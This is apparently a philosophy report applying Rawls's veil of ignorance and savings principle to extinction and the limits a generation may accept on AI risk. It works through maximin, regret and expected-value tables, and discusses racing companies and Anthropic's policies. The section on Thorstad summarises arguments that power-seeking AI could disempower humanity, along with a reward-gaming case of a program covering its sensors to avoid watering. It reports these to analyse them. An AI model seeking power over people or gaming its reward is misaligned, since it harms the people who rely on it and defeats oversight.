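If the parties ignore extinction because they are sure to exist, perhaps Rawls should have put different parties in the original position. Finneron-Burns examines the alternatives and concludes that no plausible choice of parties can account for future people.

She begins with Rawls's 1971 version, in which the parties care about their descendants. Like Hubin, she objects that this concern reaches only a generation or two ahead, so it fails to cover what Brian Barry called "sleepers," actions whose harmful effects appear only after several generations. Starting a process that would slowly make the planet uninhabitable would be an extreme example.

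In the version that Finneron-Burns associates with Rawls's later work, the parties are people who know they will exist at some time but don't know when. Her first objection, which also applies to an assembly of all actual people, is that the parties treat their own existence as fixed when it depends on the principle they choose. She adds, following Parfit, that knowing they will exist makes the parties partial, just as knowing they will be men would make them partial when choosing a principle that would disadvantage women.

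The Evidential View answers the first objection but not the complaint about partiality. Whichever way the parties regard their choice, they know that they are alive, so they have nothing to lose if other people never exist.

Finneron-Burns also considers trustees who represent whoever comes to exist. Because the trustees won't live under the principles they choose, they might accept risks for others that they would refuse for themselves. A theorist could stipulate that the trustees are too responsible to do this, but they would then resemble the impartial spectator whom Rawls rejected as a standard of justice.

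That leaves possible people, who don't know whether they will ever exist and so might be expected to worry about extinction. Finneron-Burns doubts that it makes sense to talk about what such people want, and she reports an argument by Tim Mulgan that they would choose badly even if it did. Any large population will include some people whose lives are not worth living, and a cautious party might prefer extinction to the risk of being one of them. If we assume instead that every life is worth living, a party will choose the largest possible population to maximize their chance of existing, even if everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

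Her case against the version with possible people is strong, and it is hard to see how Rawls could repair that version. Her case against the later test is weaker on savings or collapse, because parties who are certain they exist can still care about the conditions in which they will live. It is decisive only when the choice is whether there will be any people.

### Reasons that don't come from the test

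Finneron-Burns suggests that extinction might be bad without being unjust, because there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. A principle that led to extinction could then be morally objectionable, but not on grounds of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar argument about rights-based theories. Possible people have no right to be created, so a theory that only requires us to keep later people above a threshold may give us no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one.

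The encyclopedia describes an obligation that could fill part of this gap. Living people owe respect to the valuable things that earlier people left to them and their descendants, and to their contemporaries' projects that need a future. They must not deliberately destroy those things or the conditions that the projects depend on. Like Brandstedt's sixth primary good, this obligation is owed to people who live now or lived in the past. A generation that ended humanity for an extra unit of income would violate it, but the people betrayed would be that generation's ancestors and contemporaries.

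Catriona McKinnon asks what is wrong with a *risk* of extinction, apart from the badness of extinction itself. In her view, people who create or speed up a process that could end humanity undermine human security. Security extends over time, and people lose it when something threatens the goods they need to live lives of value, even if the catastrophe never comes.

McKinnon's account fits the predecessor condition better than any appeal to people who will never live. People who live under a threat exist, and they can want their predecessors not to have created it. On this account, they have a complaint even if they are lucky and the threat passes, as long as they lived under it for part of their lives. The account doesn't cover a danger that ended before they were born, as in the successful energy experiment. Nor does it show that people would do wrong if they all freely decided to have no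 children and lived out their lives in peace. Many people would regret such an ending, but it is hard to say who would have been treated unjustly.

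## How strict a limit on AI risk the test supports

Under the predecessor condition, a generation that can build very powerful AI must keep to the limit on risk it would want earlier generations to have kept to. Porter and Gibbons leave AI out of their argument because people still dispute its dangers, so the application to AI below is mostly our own. The examples involve a collapse that leaves survivors, because the condition gives little weight to people who never come to exist.

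### What the parties may know about AI

The parties may rely only on uncontroversial general facts, which seems to prevent them from considering the dangers of AI. Porter and Gibbons add that properly understanding the risk from AI with the wrong values requires a good grasp of computer science and decision theory.

By September 2026, prominent people were taking the danger seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), considers a process in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better systems ever faster. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Pachocki also wrote that people are finding AI increasingly hard to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist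 Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, acknowledges that many researchers express sympathy for such warnings in surveys, but he thinks a leading argument for them fails. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek it and end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other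 people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad grants that training can give systems the wrong goals. One program was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But he thinks more capable systems understand people too well to make such disastrous mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

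A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do while carrying out a long task on its own. Thorstad's point about the gap between useful and overriding goals is stronger. It shows that a well-known argument for catastrophe is incomplete, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe. The parties therefore can't assume either that AI will be catastrophic or that it won't be.

However, the parties can know that well-informed people disagree about such things, because the disagreement is well established. They also don't have to settle the facts about AI before choosing a rule. Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages, so the legislators who apply the principles know far more about their society than the parties who chose them. The parties can adopt a general rule for technologies whose dangers experts dispute, and later citizens can apply it to AI.

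The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in 2020 that people choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance would probably want it to be safe, with a low risk of accident and misuse. He suggested more tentatively that they would also want opportunities for human control. Few people would disagree, but this doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or how much a generation should give up to reduce it.

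One possible rule is to act only on dangers that everyone accepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as those from asbestos, for lack of scientific proof, and by the time they had proof it was often too late to prevent severe damage. People who inherited schools full of asbestos wouldn't want their predecessors to have waited, so the parties should reject this rule.

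A rule that covered every imaginable danger would be no better. Jeroen Hopster holds that a catastrophe must be minimally plausible before it justifies precautions, a condition that Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". AI seems to meet it, since even Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goals, and some of the people who build them have given warnings. How plausible a danger must be also depends on how bad it is. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) complains that discussions of AI neglect the simple safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

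### Whether to plan for the worst

Picchio thought maximin didn't suit saving, because saving offers the parties a lot to gain and no risk of an outcome they could hardly accept. AI is different because it could lead to a collapse, which they could hardly accept. He reports that Rawls thought the risk of such an outcome might be enough by itself to justify maximin. That risk also rules out maximax by Picchio's own standard, since he recommends maximax only where no outcome is that bad.

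Rawls's condition that the parties have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum is harder to meet, because AI might cure diseases and make poor countries rich. One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Rawls could also say that wealth beyond what just institutions need doesn't matter much. But that reply works better for people who already have enough. Someone whose child is dying of a disease that AI might cure has a lot to gain besides extra wealth.

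Stephen Gardiner bases a principle of precaution on Rawls's conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He thinks people who argue about precautions against climate change mostly accept the principle but disagree about whether its conditions hold. Much of the argument about AI seems similar. Two people can agree to avoid unacceptable outcomes when they would lose little by doing so, but disagree about whether AI could really take over and whether life without it is good enough.

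*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about precaution and claims that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better. To use our own example, a captain in fog slows down and posts a lookout. Under maximin, she would have stayed in port. A society might want to proceed with AI in the same careful way, but maximin wouldn't allow it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible case of unknown probabilities, finds maximin tempting in such cases but warns that it runs into serious problems.

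### Building now, building later or not building

An example invented for this report shows one of these problems. A generation can build very powerful AI now, spend years making it safer first, or not build it. If it delays, it does the safety work and the next generation gets all the benefits. If the AI fails, whenever it was built, institutions collapse and the survivors have 0 units.

| Choice | Deciding generation | Next generation if AI works | Next generation if AI fails |
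|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Build after a delay | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Do not build | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin rules out building, because 5 is the best of the worst outcomes. Since either delay or haste might lead to 0, it ranks them as equally bad, even if delay would cut the risk of failure from one in ten to one in a million. Maximax requires the generation to build now, even if failure is almost certain, because 10 is the highest number in the table.

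The parties could instead use minimax regret, which also needs no probabilities. For each option and each way things might turn out, they compare what they would get with the most that any option would have given them. They then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that supporters like this rule because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

Suppose any AI that works when built in haste would also work after a delay. The largest shortfall from building now is 9 units, which occurs if the AI fails but would have worked after a delay. The largest shortfall from delaying is 5, which occurs if the AI still fails and the next generation would have had 5 without it. The largest shortfall from never building is also 5, which occurs if the AI would have worked and given the next generation 10. The rule therefore excludes building now and ranks the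 other two options equally.

To compare the options more finely, we need probabilities. Say the AI fails with probability *p* if the generation builds now and *q* if it delays, and a party is equally likely to belong to either generation. The expected values are:

- build now: (6 + 10(1 − *p*))/2 = 8 − 5*p*;
- build after a delay: (4 + 9(1 − *q*))/2 = 6.5 − 4.5*q*;
- do not build: 5.

If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 2 percent, building now is worth 7.5, delaying 6.4 and not building 5. With *q* at 2 percent, delaying is better than building now only if the risk of building now is above about 32 percent. This limit is very lenient, because a generation could run a 30 percent risk of ruining its successors and claim that the parties would have approved.

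The result depends heavily on giving collapse a value of 0, which means that, compared with not building, losing all just institutions is only as bad as a successful AI is good. If we set collapse at −90 instead, building now at a 10 percent risk is worth 3, delaying is worth 5.5, and not building is still worth 5. Delaying then beats building now once the risk of building now is above about 5 percent. This illustrates Price's rule that the parties can accept less risk as the possible failure gets worse.

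Caution about probabilities also favors delay. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to bad outcomes. People who are averse to ambiguity decide pessimistically when they can't assign precise probabilities, while people who are averse to risk give worse outcomes extra weight simply because they are worse. Suppose collapse again has a value of 0, the risk of building now is between 5 and 50 percent, and the risk after a delay is between 1 and 10 percent. If the parties judge each option by its lowest expected value under this ambiguity, haste is worth 5.5 and delay about 6.1.

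If the parties only want to avoid risk, they can count every chance of collapse as four times larger than it is. With the original chances of 10 percent for haste and 2 percent for delay, haste is then worth 6 and delay about 6.1. Rawls gives no reason to multiply by four rather than two, so this can't give a precise limit. But these methods rank delay above haste without forbidding every risk, so they come closer than maximin or maximax to what sensible people want from precaution.

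### Putting just institutions first

The calculations so far let a party accept some chance of collapse in exchange for more income. Rawls limits such trades, because he ranks the basic liberties and the savings needed for just institutions above further economic gains. Suppose that 4 units are enough to keep institutions just and 0 units are not. The parties should then first compare how likely each choice is to preserve just institutions, and compare incomes only if those probabilities are equal.

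The next generation inherits just institutions with a probability of 90 percent if its predecessors build now, 98 percent if they delay and 100 percent if they never build. Ranking the options by this probability reverses their ranking by expected value, which put building now first and never building last. It also distinguishes delaying from building now, which maximin couldn't do. Future citizens can reasonably complain if a generation that already had enough added 8 percentage points to the risk to their courts and elections in order to have 6 units rather than 4.

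Taken strictly, though, this ranking is too demanding. It would forbid a technology that ended poverty if it carried a one-in-a-billion risk of collapse, and most policies carry some such risk. The parties need the same minimal threshold that Hopster requires for precautions. Below it, they can treat two policies as equally safe and choose the one that gives people more.

The ranking may not favor abstaining either, because a society without AI faces other dangers. If there were a 3 percent chance that a pandemic would destroy just institutions, and only well-made AI could prevent it, never building AI would leave a 97 percent chance of preserving them. Building it after a delay would give a 98 percent chance, and so would rank first. Putting institutions first is a strong argument against haste here, but it supports never building AI only if that is safer than building it after a delay.

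The 4 units also matter because if just institutions needed 5, the generation that delayed would lose its own just institutions to protect those of its successors, which Rawls's savings principle doesn't require. That generation would have to choose a shorter or cheaper delay, or share the cost with later people, for example by borrowing.

### A limit that every generation follows

The parties choose a rule for every generation, so a risk that looks acceptable for one generation to take may not be acceptable if every generation takes it. If each generation runs a risk *r* of permanently ruining its successors' institutions, the chance that those institutions survive *n* generations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

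| Risk in each generation | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 35 percent | Under 0.01 percent |

The collapse leaves survivors, so people in later generations still exist and can object to the rule. If a party is equally likely to belong to any of the first ten generations, and the risk each generation runs affects only later ones, the party has a 96 percent chance of living under just institutions when the limit is 1 percent, but only 65 percent when it is 10 percent. A generation that wants to run a 10 percent risk has to accept that every earlier generation could have run one too.

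Even a small constant risk ruins almost every society eventually, so a good rule should make the risk fall over time. If the first generation runs a 10 percent risk and each later generation runs half the risk of the one before, the chance that institutions survive forever is about 81 percent. At a constant 1 percent risk per generation, institutions would be more likely than not to fail within seventy generations. A generation's effect on later risk may therefore matter more than whether its own risk is slightly above or below a particular figure.

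Defenders of fast AI development might reply that the transition to powerful AI happens only once. If a successful transition ends the danger, the 90 percent chance of avoiding collapse applies only once. They might add that good AI would protect later people from pandemics and wars. Suppose each generation without AI runs a 1 percent risk of collapse, and a successful transition cuts this to 0.01 percent. After a hundred generations, a society that never builds AI has a 37 percent chance of still having just institutions. A society that takes a single 10 percent risk at the start has about an 89 percent chance.

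This is a good argument against abstaining from AI forever, but not for hurrying to build it. If the society waits one generation at the ordinary 1 percent risk and then builds AI at a 2 percent risk, its chance of survival is about 96 percent. Unless the risk of waiting is large, a one-generation delay matters less the longer the future that AI would protect.

The transition may not be a single event either. Pachocki expects AI systems to improve themselves without human intervention soon, and each new system could bring its own danger. If a generation builds twenty systems, each with an independent 0.5 percent risk, its total risk is again about 10 percent. A limit for each generation therefore has to cover everything it does, and companies have to share that limit. If five companies each claim a 2 percent risk as a small exception, their combined risk is also close to 10 percent.

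A generation that really faces a one-time choice can ask for a general exception, such as permission to take a larger risk once if doing so lowers all later risk by much more. The parties could accept this, since it doesn't name any generation. But because every generation could claim that its own gamble was the last, they would want any earlier generation that used the exception to have had good evidence that later risk would fall, and to have first reduced the risk as far as it reasonably could.

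### What delay may cost people now

Delaying AI also does harm, and the people harmed may be poor or ill. Gabriel thought that parties behind a veil of ignorance might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. If so, the worst-off would lose the most from a delay. Thorstad adds that doubts about catastrophic risk from AI make spending on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

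The living may still gain from delaying AI if the collapse could happen in their own lifetimes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that AI would save a million lives a year, that a collapse would kill half of humanity, and that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of collapse from 10 percent to 2 percent. Ten million people out of eight billion, about one in 800, would die because of the delay, but each person's chance of dying in a collapse would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. Someone who didn't know whether she would get a disease that AI could cure would choose to wait.

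A woman who already has the disease would choose differently. Rawls won't let us answer her by adding up the gains to everyone else, since he criticizes utilitarianism for doing that. But she can't ask the parties to consider her diagnosis when they choose, just as a rich man can't ask them to consider his wealth. She can ask society to do what it can for her during the delay. It could keep using existing AI systems for medical research while holding back the most capable ones, and pay for other treatments.

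If the collapse would come only after everyone now alive had died, delaying AI does nothing for the living. Delay is then like saving, so a generation may owe it to its successors even when its poorest members could be richer without it, though a poor society owes less than a rich one. Porter and Gibbons expect later generations to want their predecessors to have done "what they reasonably could" about existential risk. But since basic needs come first, a government can't justify a delay that leaves people hungry if it could tax richer citizens instead.

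How long a generation should delay depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every five years, while the deciding generation loses 0.2 units for each year it waits. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. If the next generation would lose 10 units in a collapse, it gains only 0.13 units from that year's delay. This is less than the deciding generation loses by waiting, so the deciding generation should build at once. If the next generation would lose 100 units, it gains 1.3 units from the first year's delay, and the deciding generation should wait about fourteen years. By then the risk is down to 1.4 percent, and the loss from waiting another year would exceed the gain.

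These calculations leave out Rawls's priority for just institutions, which would favor a longer wait. But they show that a good reason for delay eventually runs out. If a generation stops using the time to make AI safer, its poorest members still bear the burden of a delay that no longer protects anyone. The parties would want their predecessors to have done the safety research while they waited.

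### When rivals carry on

So far we have assumed that a generation acts together and keeps to its own rule, but AI companies and governments don't. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, describes a similar problem in work on climate change. Philosophers of climate justice usually begin with a target for warming that everyone should respect, then argue about how to share the costs of meeting it. Any acceptable target already excludes human extinction, so the danger of extinction never comes up while they assume that everyone complies. It comes up once people fail to do their share, as they do in reality.

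The same thing happens in the AI example when we drop strict compliance. A country that didn't build AI was sure of 5 units only because nobody else would build it either. If a rival builds it anyway, every choice could end in collapse, and maximin no longer gives the country a reason to prefer any of them. The country then has to consider how much its own decision changes the risk.

Suppose two companies race to build AI, creating a 10 percent risk of collapse that would fall to 2 percent if both slowed down. If only one slows down, the risk might fall to 8 percent because there is less pressure to hurry, or rise to 12 percent because the careful company has let a reckless one take the lead. Either way, the risk would be much lower if both companies agreed to slow down than if only one did.

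Anthropic has made both kinds of decision. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

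The February change makes sense if a pause by one company would only help less careful rivals. But if every company followed the same rule, none would pause in a close race, however bad the safeguards were, because none would have a significant lead. People who inherited the results wouldn't want all their predecessors to have followed that rule. They would prefer one that required each company to slow down if the others did, to let outsiders check that it had, and to help bring about an agreement on these terms.

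Amodei's proposals come closer to this second rule. They also fit Rawls's natural duty to help establish just arrangements that don't exist yet, when the burden isn't too great. One company can't create a global agreement, but it can let evaluators in, publish what they find and support laws that bind both it and its rivals. It doesn't have to be ahead of them to do any of this. Pachocki expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and this would be easier for each company if it could see that the others had.

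A company may still say that it has to continue because someone worse would take its place. McLaughlin reports a similar worry about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its advocates sometimes present it as the lesser evil in an emergency, and critics fear that this lets them avoid the usual standards of justification. With AI, the company making the argument also profits from it and judges for itself how reckless its rivals are. The argument may sometimes be right, but successors would want outsiders to have checked it. Even then, it justifies only the risk the company must take to keep the worse rival from setting the pace of development.

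McLaughlin thinks the most promising use of existential risk in nonideal theory is to help settle what protesters may do when others won't comply, though he takes no side on particular tactics. Rawls required civil disobedience to be peaceful and public, but only in a nearly just state. McLaughlin doubts that states with high emissions qualify, and he thinks the known injustices of climate change might justify less civil protest even without a danger of extinction. AI protesters have a harder case to make if they rely only on a catastrophe that experts still dispute. McLaughlin doesn't discuss what companies owe, but a disputed danger can be enough to require a company to slow down and accept inspection, because the company loses little if the danger turns out to be unreal. Justifying sabotage of its data centers would require much better evidence.
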